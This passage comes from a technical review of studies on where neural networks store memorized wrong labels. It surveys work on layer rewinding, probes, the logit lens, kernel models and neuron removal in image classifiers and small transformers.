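In each layer, the activations for 50 images with the same label form a cloud of points, which Stephenson and colleagues call a manifold. CIFAR-100 has 100 labels, so there are 100 clouds. Suppose we assign each cloud to one of two groups at random and look for a flat boundary with one group on each side. Such a boundary is easier to find in a space with more dimensions. The manifold capacity is the largest number of clouds per dimension for which most assignments have such a boundary.

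A flat boundary can usually separate randomly scattered points if there are no more than about two per dimension. If the 50 images with one label are scattered at random, each label contributes 50 separate points, so the capacity is 2/50, or 0.04. If all 50 fell on the same spot, it would be about 2. The capacity is also higher when the clouds have a smaller radius and a lower dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which they extend.

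Stephenson and colleagues calculated these measures for ten random seeds, which determined the starting weights and the false labels. At the epoch with the best test accuracy, the restored images showed the same pattern as test images. Their capacity rose in the deeper layers while their radius and dimension fell, even though the network was learning random labels for them. The capacity for permuted images stayed near 0.04 in every layer, so the network had not yet begun to arrange images by their false labels.

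By the end of training, the early layers had hardly changed. But in the last few convolutional layers, the capacity for permuted images rose sharply as their clouds became smaller and simpler, while the capacity for restored images fell. These layers were separating images that earlier layers had grouped by class and regrouping them by training label.

The same change appeared in the last two layers analyzed in ResNet-18 and, more weakly, in the last three of AlexNet. It came earlier in a five-layer fully connected network trained on artificial data, where the permuted clouds became easier to separate after the second layer. The pattern in the convolutional networks held across a wide range of noise levels and agrees with the factorization experiments of Collins and colleagues, in which partial label noise affected only later layers but fully random labels also changed earlier ones.

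### Rewinding the last convolutional layer

If memorization happens in the last layers, rewinding them should undo its effects. To test this, Stephenson and colleagues rewound one layer of the trained VGG-16 at a time to many different epochs. Rewinding only the last convolutional layer brought test accuracy to more than 90% of the best they could get by stopping training early. Rewinding an early layer did not help, because its later states always worked better than its earlier ones.

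Rewinding the last layer of AlexNet also repaired much of the damage to test accuracy. In ResNet-18, rewinding either of the last two layers had an effect. The final layer worked best with its random starting weights, so training that layer had made the network worse at classifying new images.

In VGG-16, the three fully connected layers after the last convolutional layer contain more than half of the network's weights, and they kept their final weights throughout. The experiment shows that changing one late layer can stop the false labels from damaging the classification of new images, but it doesn't show that this layer stores those labels. They may be stored in the layers after it and stop affecting classification because the input to those layers has changed.

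### Why false labels have little effect at first

Stephenson and colleagues found that memorization starts slowly because the gradients from permuted images nearly cancel one another. They also ruled out small gradients as the reason early layers memorize less, because the gradients they measured in those layers did not become small until well after memorization.

Consider the weight that connects a unit in the second-to-last layer to the output for "cat". Its gradient is the average over all images of

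(*p* − *y*)(*φ* − *φ̄*),

where *p* is the probability the network gives to "cat", *y* is 1 if the training label is "cat" and 0 otherwise, *φ* is the unit's activation for the image, and *φ̄* is its average activation. An untrained network gives every class about the same probability. Since *p* is then nearly constant and the differences *φ* − *φ̄* average to zero, the part of the gradient with *p* disappears. Only images labeled "cat" contribute to the rest.

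Suppose the unit responds to fur, with an activation of 0.9 for furry animals, 0.1 for everything else and 0.5 on average. Each correctly labeled cat pushes the weight up by 0.4, so 100 of them add up to 40. Among 100 images with a random label of "cat", about half show something furry and push the weight up by 0.4, while the others push it down by 0.4. Their total is typically about 4, up or down. With more images, this remainder becomes smaller relative to the total from the true labels.

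The gradients that Stephenson and colleagues measured early in training agreed with this account, except that permuted images already considerably influenced the last two layers of AlexNet. Because the cancellation occurs in every layer, the argument explains when memorization happens better than where it happens.

Two studies from 2026 differ on whether networks learn the true classes before they fit wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes found that their network learned the true classes first even with 80% of the MNIST labels wrong. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* found the opposite order when every training step used the whole dataset, and also found it in a three-layer network on MNIST. A single mislabeled example can then receive a stronger training signal than a correctly labeled one, so the network may fit the mislabeled example sooner even if the gradients of the mislabeled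 examples largely cancel.

### Prediction depth

In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) also linked memorization to late layers. They followed individual images through a network to find the layer at which the network's answer is effectively settled.

Probes are placed at the input, after a number of layers, and at the output. Each probe finds the 30 training images whose activations in that layer are most similar to those of the image being classified, and returns their most common label. The prediction depth is the first layer where the probe and all later probes return the network's final answer. Suppose the final answer is "cat" and the probes, starting at the input (layer 0), return "ship", "cat", "dog", "cat", "cat" and "cat". The prediction depth is then 3. The match at layer 1 doesn't count, because the probe at layer 2 returns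 "dog".

Images that were visually confusing or mislabeled had greater prediction depths. The depths agreed well between training runs and between similar architectures. Networks tended to learn images with smaller prediction depths earlier in training.

Baldock and colleagues then randomized 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained VGG-16 with five random seeds. In the earlier layers, the probes tended to assign the mislabeled images to their true classes. In later layers, they predicted the true class less often and the false label more often. This shift from true classes to false labels across layers resembled the shift over the course of training.

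However, a probe based on 30 neighbors can return a false label only if that label is the most common among similar images. It therefore detects memorization only after the network has grouped the image with others that share its training label. An earlier layer could already contain a faint signal that singles out the image, which the probe would not detect.

Late grouping also occurs without false labels. Baldock and colleagues trained a network on part of CIFAR-10 with very small steps and a loss that falls to zero as soon as the correct label has the highest score. This network grouped its training images by label only in the last layers, so a large prediction depth can result from the training method and is not in itself a sign of memorization.

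Late layers can also override a correct answer on images the network has not seen. On 100 images that were hard to classify without their labels, the full ResNet-18 was 25% accurate, while a probe after layer 4 was 98% accurate. Selecting these images required knowing their labels, so the same method would not work on new, unlabeled images.

### The case against late layers

Maini and colleagues tested the idea that memorization takes place in the late layers, using two ResNets, with 9 and 50 layers, and a small vision transformer. They trained the models for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, MNIST and photographs of house numbers, with 10% of the labels changed to wrong ones.

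They first asked which layers the false labels influence most. In each layer, they compared the size of the gradient from mislabeled images with that from correctly labeled ones. The mislabeled images were only a tenth of the data, but their total gradient was about as large as that of all the others, so each had roughly ten times as much influence on average. This was similar across layers, including the last. The result also held with 5% and 20% label noise.

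The two gradients pointed in roughly opposite directions. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between them stayed below −0.75 in all layers for most of epochs 10 to 30 (−1 means exactly opposite). A step that helped the network fit the false labels therefore tended to worsen its fit to the true ones. Maini and colleagues took this as evidence that fitting false labels interferes with learning the true ones.

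Some of this opposition is unavoidable, however, because the total gradient is close to zero near a minimum of the training loss, which makes its two parts almost equal and opposite. The measurements show that false labels influence every layer, but a layer can change during memorization without storing any of the memorized labels.

Layer rewinding is more informative because it tests what the network can still do. Before epoch 30, the network gave fewer than 20% of the mislabeled images their assigned labels. Yet rewinding a single layer, even one of the final layers, to its state from before epoch 30 often left accuracy on these images intact. In those cases, changes in the other layers were enough to produce the false labels.

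Which layers were critical depended on the architecture and the data. In ResNet-50, the third of four groups of layers mattered most on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. Largely the same layers mattered for false labels as for true ones, so rewinding them may simply have broken the network.

### Retraining a layer without the false labels

To separate these possibilities, Maini and colleagues reset one layer at a time to its starting weights, froze all the others, and retrained the reset layer only on correctly labeled images. For most layers of ResNet-9, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabeled images their false labels after this retraining.

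If the network again predicts the false labels, the layer is redundant for memorization. Its new weights come from training without the mislabeled images, so the information about those images must be in the other layers. For example, if the earlier layers represent a frog mislabeled as a truck much like the real trucks, a last layer trained only on correctly labeled images will classify the frog as a truck.

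If the false labels do not return, the test is inconclusive, because the original layer may only have passed on a signal from elsewhere. Many settings of the layer's weights can fit the correctly labeled images equally well, so if those images don't depend on the signal, retraining may not restore it. The false labels then disappear even though another layer stores them.

In the fifth layer of the MNIST network, for example, accuracy on the false labels rose above 70% during retraining, then fell below 10% by the end. Because a layer can recover most of the false labels and then lose them again, Maini and colleagues count high accuracy at any point during retraining as proof that the layer is redundant.

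A successful test shows only that the network can do without that one layer. If two layers each stored a full copy of a memory, both would test as redundant. Several layers may therefore store a memory jointly or in duplicate, even though most layers were found to be redundant.

Maini and colleagues repeated the experiments with naturally atypical images instead of label noise. They chose images that networks classify correctly less than half the time when trained without them. Rewinding again pointed to several layers. In the retraining test, each layer of ResNet-9 could be retrained on typical images alone, and the network still classified the atypical ones correctly. This suggests that such memories are even more dispersed than memories of false labels. The evidence is a little weaker, however, because a network can sometimes classify an atypical image correctly without having seen it,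 but can't arrive at a false label that way. Maini and colleagues then looked for individual neurons instead of whole layers.

### How both sides can be right

The two main studies differ in several ways that could affect the result.

| | Stephenson and colleagues | Maini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise in the main experiments | 50% | 10% |
| Datasets | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10, MNIST, house numbers |
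| Length of training | up to 1,000 epochs | 50 epochs |
| Architectures | AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 | ResNet-9, ResNet-50, vision transformer |
| Main outcome after rewinding | accuracy on test images | accuracy on mislabeled training images |

The most important difference is probably whether the outcome measured is accuracy on new images or memory of the false labels. Suppose a network has memorized 100 false labels and, as a side effect, misclassifies 300 new images that resemble the mislabeled ones. Rewinding a late layer might correct the predictions for 250 of the new images but leave 95 of the false labels in place, because the memorized images produce a stronger response. Rewinding would then undo most of the harm to accuracy on new images while erasing almost none of the memorized labels.

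The accuracy of the rewound VGG-16 on its training images supports this explanation. Stephenson and colleagues found that restoring old weights in a late layer reduced this accuracy less than restoring them in an early layer, so by this measure the later layers settled sooner. Maini and colleagues' experiment gave a similar result.

The other differences may matter too. ResNets have critical layers in more places than VGG networks even when trained on true labels, and training for 1,000 epochs gives the last layers more time to change. The noise level is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the clouds in Stephenson and colleagues' networks changed in the same way at many noise levels.

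The two sides also use "where" in different senses. One means the layer in which a false label becomes readable and the other means the layer that stores it, and these can be different layers. Imagine a ten-layer network with a unit in layer 2 that responds only to one mislabeled photograph of a frog. Layers 3 to 9 pass this signal on among many others, and layer 10 turns it into the answer "truck". Before layer 10, the photograph's activations mostly resemble those of other frogs, so cloud measurements and nearest-neighbor probes would point to layer 10 as the location of the memory, even though ablating the unit in layer 2 would erase it.

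### Information that becomes readable with depth

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) found that individual images became easier to tell apart in later layers of a 12-layer vision transformer. They trained the network on ImageNet with true labels. They also gave each training image one of 100,000 random labels and trained a simple probe after each layer to predict it. The probes did not affect the rest of the network.

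After the first layer, the probe got almost none of the random labels right. Accuracy rose with depth and reached about 70% at the end of the network. A probe attached to an untrained network failed, so the result depends on what the network has learned.

The first layer contains at least as much information about individual images as any later layer, because all later layers compute their activations from its output. However, a simple probe can use this information only after several layers of processing have changed its form. Even when a probe can use the information, the network itself may not.

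Becker and colleagues then penalized the network whenever the probe after the last layer predicted a random label correctly. Probe accuracy on the random labels fell in the last three layers but rose in layers 2 to 6. Probes for the true classes also became more accurate in earlier layers. The penalty seems to have shifted the step from image-specific features to class labels into earlier layers. If so, memorization has no fixed place even within one architecture, and a method applied only to the last layer could miss it.

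Penalizing all 12 layers suppressed the random labels in every layer but did not improve test accuracy, whereas penalizing only the last layer raised it by 1.5%, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has far fewer images, the penalty lowered test accuracy, perhaps because networks need to memorize more when they have few training examples.

### Language classification

The most systematic comparison of methods comes from language models. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, fine-tuned four 12-layer models on 12 classification tasks, such as recognizing hate speech or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They changed 15% of the training labels to wrong ones and looked for the memorized labels in four ways:

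- They reset layers and retrained them on correctly labeled examples, as Maini and colleagues had done, but also reset several neighboring layers at once.
- They swapped layers with those of a model fine-tuned on the true labels.
- They measured how large the gradient in each layer was when they tried to make the model forget the false labels.
- They trained probes to tell mislabeled from correctly labeled examples, and recorded how much the probes improved from one layer to the next.

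Dankers and Titov first checked whether these methods could locate memorization when they already knew where it was. In this control, they trained only two neighboring layers on the task with false labels, but trained the whole model on a second task. Retraining and swapping nearly always identified one of the two layers. Gradients and probes did so only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. They note that the control suits retraining and swapping especially well because it confines memorization to whole layers. Still, the result is a reason to trust interventions such as retraining and swapping more than gradient sizes or probe results when they disagree.

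In the experiments, changing a single layer rarely removed much memorization. For most combinations of model and task, changing even the most sensitive layer affected fewer than 15% of the mislabeled examples. In the two tasks examined most closely, removing the false labels completely required changing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones, especially in tasks that test language understanding, such as comparing the meanings of two sentences.

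To see why, they drew a line between the centers of two classes in each layer and tracked the mislabeled examples along it. The examples moved gradually from the center of their true class toward the center of their assigned class, and no single layer caused the whole shift. Replacing the lower six layers prevented the shift in every task, but replacing the upper six prevented it in only a few. In many tasks, the examples had already moved too far by the time they reached the upper layers.

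The crossing to the false class happened in later layers for tasks where the model generalized better, with a rank correlation of 0.75 across all models and tasks. Many of the tasks with late crossings had more than two classes, but reducing them to two classes changed the crossings only slightly. Dankers and Titov conclude that the idea that early layers generalize and late layers memorize is partly true, mainly for tasks that a model has learned well.

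It is unclear whether memorization also happens in earlier layers when an image task is harder. In ResNet-50, the most critical layers were earlier on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which is easier. But in VGG-16, the change came in the last layers on CIFAR-100, which is harder than both.

The most important layers also depend on model size. In a 24-layer model, they were the middle layers, although the order of the tasks was similar. Dankers and Titov analyzed the mislabeled examples only as a group, so memorization could look dispersed even if each example depended on fewer layers, as long as those layers differed between examples.

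Studies also disagree about where language models memorize text that they recite word for word. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) contrasts studies that emphasize the lower layers with one that reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) followed memorized passages through the training of the Pythia language models. They found that layers throughout each model contributed to memorization, with the largest contributions coming from the lower layers.

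## Does a network that has memorized wrong labels still represent the right ones?

A network that has memorized the label "truck" for a photograph of a frog outputs "truck", but its inner layers may still represent a frog. Stephenson and colleagues found that early layers kept grouping mislabeled images by their true classes, and the weight edit by Merullo and colleagues restored the true labels of most such images. Since 2025, several studies have looked for the right labels more directly, mostly with probes. They address two questions that can have different answers: whether the layers contain better information about new images than the output shows, and whether the layers keep the true classes of the mislabeled training images.

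### A probe fitted on the wrong labels

In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) tested whether a probe could classify new images better than the network it was attached to. They redrew 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the training labels at random, then trained each network until it fit at least 99% of the labels or reached 500 epochs. With ten classes, redrawing 80% of the labels makes 72% of them wrong.

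The probe uses the same noisy labels as the network. For a given layer, it takes the activations of all training images labeled "cat", including the mislabeled ones, and finds the principal components that account for 99% of their variation. These components span the subspace for "cat", and each other label gets its own subspace in the same way. To classify a new image, the probe measures the angle between the image's activations and each subspace, then picks the label with the smallest angle. For example, if the "cat" subspace is the horizontal axis and the "dog" subspace is the line y = x, an image with activations (3, 1) is 18° from "cat" and 27° from "dog", so the probe labels the image "cat".

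The table shows accuracy on new images. In the last column, the probe uses the true training labels, although the network learned from the noisy ones.

| Network and dataset | Labels redrawn | Network's output | Probe, noisy labels | Probe, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 40% | 73.3% | 96.5% | 96.7% |
| | 80% | 32.1% | 83.4% | 95.8% |
| Convolutional, pictures of clothes | 40% | 61.4% | 81.9% | 81.7% |
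| | 80% | 25.6% | 73.9% | 79.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 40% | 51.5% | 62.0% | 68.1% |
| | 80% | 20.0% | 43.9% | 65.8% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 40% | 20.5% | 31.4% | 34.7% |
| | 80% | 3.4% | 5.0% | 15.0% |

The probe beat the network in every case with 20% to 80% of the labels redrawn, except for ResNet-18 at 20%, where it did slightly worse. These figures are for the layer where the probe did best on the test images, so they slightly overstate its performance. Finding that layer also requires some correctly labeled images.

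### What the probe adds

Part of this gain comes from the probe, because summarizing many noisy labels removes much of the noise. Suppose 80% of the MNIST labels are redrawn at random. Of the images labeled "3", 28% really show a 3 and 8% show each of the other digits. The average of this group is 20% of the way from the average of all images to the average of the real 3s. The same is true of every label, so the group averages differ in the same directions as the true class averages, but only 20% as much. The same reasoning applies to any activations that the labels have not influenced, including those of an untrained network.

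Ketha and Ramaswamy repeated the test on untrained networks. When more than 20% of the labels were redrawn, the probe did better on an untrained network than the trained network's output did. Beating the output is therefore weak evidence that training preserved anything. It is fairer to compare the same probe on trained and untrained networks, and the probe usually did better on the trained network in at least one layer. However, it did better on the untrained network for MNIST with 80% of the labels redrawn, the case with the largest gain in the table. That gain, from 32.1% to 83.4%, therefore doesn't show that the trained network had learned useful features.

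The evidence is stronger when the probe uses true labels. With these labels, the probe did better on the trained network than on the untrained one in at least one layer of every network tested. Even after training on wholly random labels, it reached 95% accuracy on MNIST and 69% on clothes, but only 4% on CIFAR-100. Umar and colleagues had found that training on random labels made a hidden layer less useful than an untrained one, but their networks had only one hidden layer, while the MNIST network here had four, any of which could give the best result.

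The results are less consistent for the mislabeled training images. With 40% of the labels redrawn, the probe fitted on noisy labels gave the true class for 91% of the mislabeled images with a convolutional network trained on MNIST and 79% with the one trained on images of clothes. With AlexNet on CIFAR-100, the probe gave the true class for only 0.4%, although it was 11 percentage points more accurate than the network on new images. A layer can therefore contain useful information about new images even when a probe fitted to it reproduces nearly all the false labels.

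AlexNet may still have represented the true classes of those images, because the probe can memorize labels too. Ketha and Ramaswamy showed that the probe can do this by training AlexNet on true labels and fitting the probe on labels of which 80% had been redrawn. The probe reproduced about five times as many of these labels as the network did, although the network had never been trained on the false ones. A probe fitted on true labels can also overstate how well a network represents the true classes. When they fitted such a probe to an AlexNet trained with 40% of its labels redrawn, it gave 99.3% of the mislabeled images their true class but classified only 34.7% of new images correctly. Most of the 99.3% must therefore have come from the labels used to fit the probe. To test whether a layer represents an image's true class, an experimenter should leave that image out when fitting the probe.

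### Moving the hidden accuracy to the output

In a March 2026 follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy applied the probe throughout training. In most networks, the probe's accuracy on new images rose with the network's and peaked at about the same time. The network's accuracy then fell sharply as it fitted the false labels, while the probe's accuracy in the best layers fell less and leveled off. The accuracy the probe recovers therefore seems to be mostly left over from early in training, when networks learn the true classes. Stopping training early can also preserve this accuracy. On MNIST with 80% of the labels redrawn, the network was more than 90% accurate at its best epoch, compared with 83.4% for the probe at the end of training.

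ResNet-18 was an exception. When many labels were redrawn, the probe on some of its early layers was more accurate before the network was trained than the network ever became, and in the first of these layers the probe's accuracy hardly changed during training. These layers have 16,384 activations per image, and the probe seems to have benefited more from their size than from anything the network learned.

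The angle probe is also more complicated than a network's output layer, because it compares sums of squared activations, while an output layer only adds up weighted activations. Ketha and Ramaswamy therefore built a simpler probe that uses one direction per label. Each direction is the first principal component of the activations for images with that label, pointing toward the average of those activations. The probe picks the label whose direction best matches an image's activations. It often did better than the angle probe, though not in the early layers of ResNet-18. It also did better on trained networks than on untrained ones in all but one case, AlexNet on small ImageNet images with 80% of the labels redrawn.

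An output layer can make the same calculation as the probe, so replacing its weights with the probe's directions and setting its biases to zero made the network give the same answers as the probe on its last hidden layer. In most cases, this improved accuracy on new images without further training. In several of the edited networks, accuracy on the noisy training labels settled near the share of labels that were true, as expected if the network still predicted the true labels but no longer predicted the false ones. The edit did not help ResNet-18 in the same way, and often reduced its accuracy when fewer labels were redrawn, because probes on its later layers were no more accurate than the network's own output.

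The edit shows that the last hidden layer often contains information that an ordinary output layer could use. But the original output layer may not have used it, and training doesn't favor using it. When Ketha and Ramaswamy made the edit after 40 epochs and then trained on the noisy labels for another 60, accuracy on new images usually fell again, although often less than without the edit. They ran this experiment only once for each setting.

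The choice of probe also affects how much hidden accuracy one finds. Logistic regression, a standard linear probe trained to reduce its errors on the training labels, was usually less accurate on new images than the one-direction probe. In most networks, its accuracy fell along with the network's own at one or two layers. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that logistic regression does worse because it is trained to fit the false labels, while the simpler probe only summarizes each group.

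### Correct sums behind wrong answers

Arithmetic is a clearer test than images because we know which steps lead to the right answer. *Reason to Rote* describes small transformers trained on two tasks, usually with 5% of the answers wrong. In one, the network adds two four-digit numbers, and a false sum differs from the correct sum in every digit. In the other, it answers questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" after learning separately that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen. Both networks memorized nearly all the false answers and still answered new questions correctly.

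The researchers considered two explanations. The network might have separate mechanisms for calculating answers and recalling memorized ones, and skip the calculation when a question matches one it has memorized. In that case, the correct answer should be absent from its layers. Alternatively, the network might always calculate the correct answer and replace it with the memorized one near the end.

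For addition, they used the logit lens, which applies the network's output layer to the activations of an earlier layer to show what the network would answer if it stopped there. They looked only at the first digit of each sum. In the second-to-last layer, the logit lens gave the correct digit for about half the mislabeled problems and the false digit for about 10%. In the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. A much larger network, with the architecture of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B but trained from scratch on the same task, showed the same switch from correct to false digits.

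The logit lens can't learn the task itself because it has nothing to fit, but a linear probe could. If one number starts with 3 and the other with 2, the probe can predict that the sum starts with 5, which is right unless the remaining digits add up to 1,000 or more. The researchers estimate that memorizing these pairs of first digits would give a probe about 50% accuracy even if the network had not calculated the sums.

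A linear probe on one middle layer identified the correct person for more than 30% of the mislabeled questions about people, compared with 5% for guessing among 20 people. The probe was fitted on 80% of these questions and tested on the rest, so it could not have memorized the answers it was tested on. However, with 5% label noise the test set had only 64 questions, and the same probe on an untrained network would be a stronger baseline than guessing.

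The best evidence that the network uses these intermediate results comes from removing them. To answer the example question correctly, the network has to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew. If it had simply memorized a false answer to the whole question, it would not need Drew. The researchers fitted a probe to find the intermediate person in a layer, removed the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until a new probe was less than 10% accurate. The network then became much less likely to give its memorized false answers, especially when the directions were removed from an early layer. Its accuracy on new questions fell even more. The false answers therefore depended partly on the same intermediate step as the correct ones.

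In the addition network, the researchers replaced the activations of the fully connected layers with those from earlier in training, when the network could add but had not yet memorized the false sums. This greatly weakened the false answers and hardly affected answers to new sums. For example, the network had memorized 3536 + 4028 = 6108, although the correct answer is 7564. The unit that mattered most for this memory was normally active for sums between 7,000 and 9,000. Memorization lowered its activation for this problem from 2.07 to 0.18 but left its general pattern much the same.

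The network seems to switch to the false answer at the first digit. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the network completed the sum almost perfectly, although it had been trained only on the false answer. This supports the idea that the network replaces a correct result, but the experiment with the intermediate person shows that the replacement also relies on part of the calculation. Whether the same happens in image classifiers is uncertain, because we can't name the intermediate steps they use to recognize a frog.

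### Reading arbitrary labels from a clean network

Conversely, a network trained on true labels seems to contain the information it would need to memorize false ones. Becker and colleagues used a linear probe to read about 70% of the random labels from the last layer of their ImageNet network.

This information accumulated during training. The probe's accuracy began to rise shortly before the network's training and test accuracy separated at around epoch 20. The probe trained alongside the network, so it might have improved only because it had more time to learn. Becker and colleagues ruled this out by freezing the network after each epoch and training a new probe from scratch. These probes also did poorly on the early versions of the network.

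The 70% figure still depends on the size of the probe. A linear probe has a separate set of weights for each possible label, so more labels give it more capacity. On CIFAR-100, a large enough probe could recover every random label, while one with only 1,024 possible labels could do so only for small parts of the dataset. A score from such a probe is therefore meaningful only when compared with the scores of other networks or layers tested with the same probe.

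To test whether this information about individual images matters, Becker and colleagues penalized the network when the probe succeeded. The penalty might have made the information unreadable only to that particular probe, so they trained a new one after the penalized training had ended. The new probe recovered only 14.65% of the random labels, so most of the information was no longer available to a linear probe. When they added 10% label noise to ImageNet, the penalty made the network reproduce fewer of the false labels, while accuracy on the correctly labeled training images stayed high and test accuracy rose. This suggests that the network had been using information about individual images to store false labels.

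To check whether the penalty helped for some other reason, they also drew new random labels after every epoch, so that the probe had nothing stable to learn. With these labels, the penalty no longer improved test accuracy.

Without label noise, the penalty improved test accuracy on ImageNet only when the network trained on a large part of the dataset. On a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes, the penalized network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. This fits Feldman and Zhang's finding that memorizing unusual examples can help a network classify new ones.

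However, the probe's success on an image is a poor indicator of whether that image is a memorized example. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy on individual images had a correlation of only 0.08 with Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores. A network may be able to tell an ordinary picture apart from all others without needing it in the training set.

### How one model can learn a rule and its exceptions

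In one mathematical model, a learner can store false labels without damaging the general rule it learns. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, studied a learner trained on lists of *d* random numbers, each labeled +1 or −1. For a fraction 1 − *ε* of the training examples, the label follows a rule and is the sign of a fixed weighted sum of the input. The remaining fraction *ε* are "facts", whose labels come from coin flips. The training data doesn't mark which labels are which.

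During training, the facts are the same as label noise, but Farné and colleagues judge the result differently. A good model has to keep both the memorization error and the generalization error low. The memorization error is the share of facts that the trained model gets wrong, and the generalization error is the share of new inputs on which it breaks the rule.

A purely linear model can't do this. If it learns the rule perfectly, it gets about half the facts wrong, and if it bends to fit them, it follows the rule less well. Farné and colleagues therefore studied kernel methods, which compare an input with every training input and add up the similarities, each multiplied by a learned weight. If *ρ* is the normalized product of two inputs, close to 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for unrelated ones, a simple kernel is

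*K*(*ρ*) = *μ*₁²*ρ* + *μ*⋆²*ρ*².

The linear term lets the model learn the rule, and the squared term lets it store exceptions. Suppose each input has 10,000 numbers and there are 10,000 training examples. The value of *ρ* for two different inputs is typically about 0.01, and its square is about 0.0001. For a new input, 10,000 linear terms with mixed signs and similar weights typically add up to about 1, while the squared terms add up to about 0.01. For a training input, the model also compares the input with itself, and the square is then 1. The squared term can therefore change the answer for a stored example while hardly affecting new inputs.

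Farné and colleagues calculated both errors in the limit of many examples and many dimensions. If the penalty on large weights is close to zero, any kernel with a nonzero *μ*⋆ reproduces all the facts. How well it learns the rule depends on the ratio of the two terms. For the squared loss, the best ratio is

*μ*⋆² / *μ*₁² = π / (2(1 − *ε*)²) − 1.

At this ratio, the model reproduces every fact and has the lowest generalization error that any of these kernels can reach with the squared loss, whatever the penalty. The ratio is 0.94 with 10% facts and 5.28 with 50%, so more exceptions require a larger squared term. If the squared term is too small, the model can still learn the rule equally well, but only with a penalty that prevents it from reproducing some facts. If the term is too large, the model reproduces every fact but learns the rule less well.

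In an example with 10% facts and about 2.2 training examples per dimension, the best generalization error with the squared loss was 20.84%, compared with a lowest possible error of 20.08% for any method. The gap matters more with larger datasets, because the error of these models is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, while the lowest possible error is inversely proportional to the number itself. With 100 times as much data, the models' error would fall to a tenth and the lowest possible error to a hundredth. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any neural network can match the faster rate and still remember all the facts.

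Another version of the task used CIFAR-10 photographs, with cats and dogs following the rule and cars receiving random labels. Kernel methods showed a similar trade-off between memorization and generalization. Deeper networks that learned their own features reduced this trade-off, memorizing the car labels while classifying new cats and dogs better than the kernel methods did. This task is easier than ordinary label noise because every exception is a car, so a network can learn to treat cars differently from animals. With ordinary label noise, it has no such cue to separate a frog mislabeled as a truck from correctly labeled frogs.

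## Can the memory of a single example be traced to a few neurons?

When Maini and colleagues retrained one layer of a network without the false labels, the network usually still reproduced those labels, so most layers were not individually necessary for remembering them. A memory could still depend on a few units scattered over several layers, so the researchers searched for the units responsible for individual answers. They compare this idea to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

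### Removing units until the answer changes

The search starts with one training image that the network classifies as its training label says, and proceeds as follows:

1. Add random noise to the image five times and average the network's outputs over the five noisy copies.
2. Give each unit a score, the gradient of (loss on this image − average loss on a random batch of training images).
3. Set the unit with the highest score to zero.
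4. If the network still gives the image its training label, repeat the search on the damaged network. Otherwise, stop and count the removed units.

Suppose removing unit A would raise the loss on the image by 2 and the average loss by 1.5, while removing unit B would raise the loss on the image by 1.2 and the average loss by 0.1. Each unit's score is the difference between the two increases, which is 0.5 for A and 1.1 for B. The search therefore removes B, although A matters more for the image. It uses the gradient to estimate these effects without removing every unit in turn.

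A tiny, carefully chosen change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. A search guided by gradients might exploit this weakness through units that have nothing to do with memory. Averaging over noisy copies makes this harder.

Maini and colleagues applied the search to 1,000 correctly labeled and 1,000 mislabeled images from CIFAR-10, using ResNet-9 networks trained with 10% label noise. For each image, they counted the units they had to remove to change the network's answer, and averaged that count over 30 training runs. The mean was 5.1 units for mislabeled images and 15.7 for correctly labeled ones, and more than 90% of the memorized images needed fewer than ten. Removing the units for a mislabeled image also left accuracy on the rest of the training set 10% higher than removing those for a correctly labeled one. In both groups, the units came from several layers, and largely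 from the same ones.

The count can also help find labeling errors. A randomly chosen mislabeled image had a lower count than a randomly chosen correctly labeled one about 89% of the time (an AUC of 0.89). Two methods that use no information about units did about as well. Ranking images by how late the network learned them scored 0.87, and ranking them by how soon it forgot them once they were left out of training scored 0.93. Detecting mislabeled images this well therefore doesn't require finding where their labels are stored.

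### Weak answers and concentrated memories

The number of units that must be removed to change an answer depends on how far its score leads the others, as well as on how many units support it. Suppose an image of a frog has the false label "truck". Twenty units each add one point to the score for "truck", and other units give "frog" 17 points. "Truck" leads by three points, so removing four of the twenty units changes the answer. For a correctly labeled frog, suppose twenty units also add one point each to "frog", but "truck" gets only four points. Changing that answer takes 17 removals.

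In this example, removing four units was enough to change the answer, but those units held only a fifth of the memory. The other 16 units still support "truck".

Mislabeled images may well have small leads of this kind. The networks in Maini and colleagues' experiments learned most of the false labels in the last 20 of 50 epochs, and *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that images a network has only just learned to classify correctly lie very close to the decision boundary. Baldock and colleagues found that test images with greater prediction depth had smaller leads over the second-best label (correlation −0.70) and needed smaller pixel changes to change the network's answer (−0.69). Mislabeled training images also have great prediction depths, but these correlations come from test images. Longer training might reduce the difference, since Arpit and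 colleagues note that training keeps pushing images away from the boundary after the network has learned them.

The smaller damage to other images is also hard to interpret, because the search removed only about a third as many units for mislabeled images. Some of the difference may have another cause: a correctly labeled frog image probably shares units with other frog images, so removing enough units to change its prediction is likely to change some of theirs. Measuring this effect separately would require comparing the damage after removing equal numbers of units.

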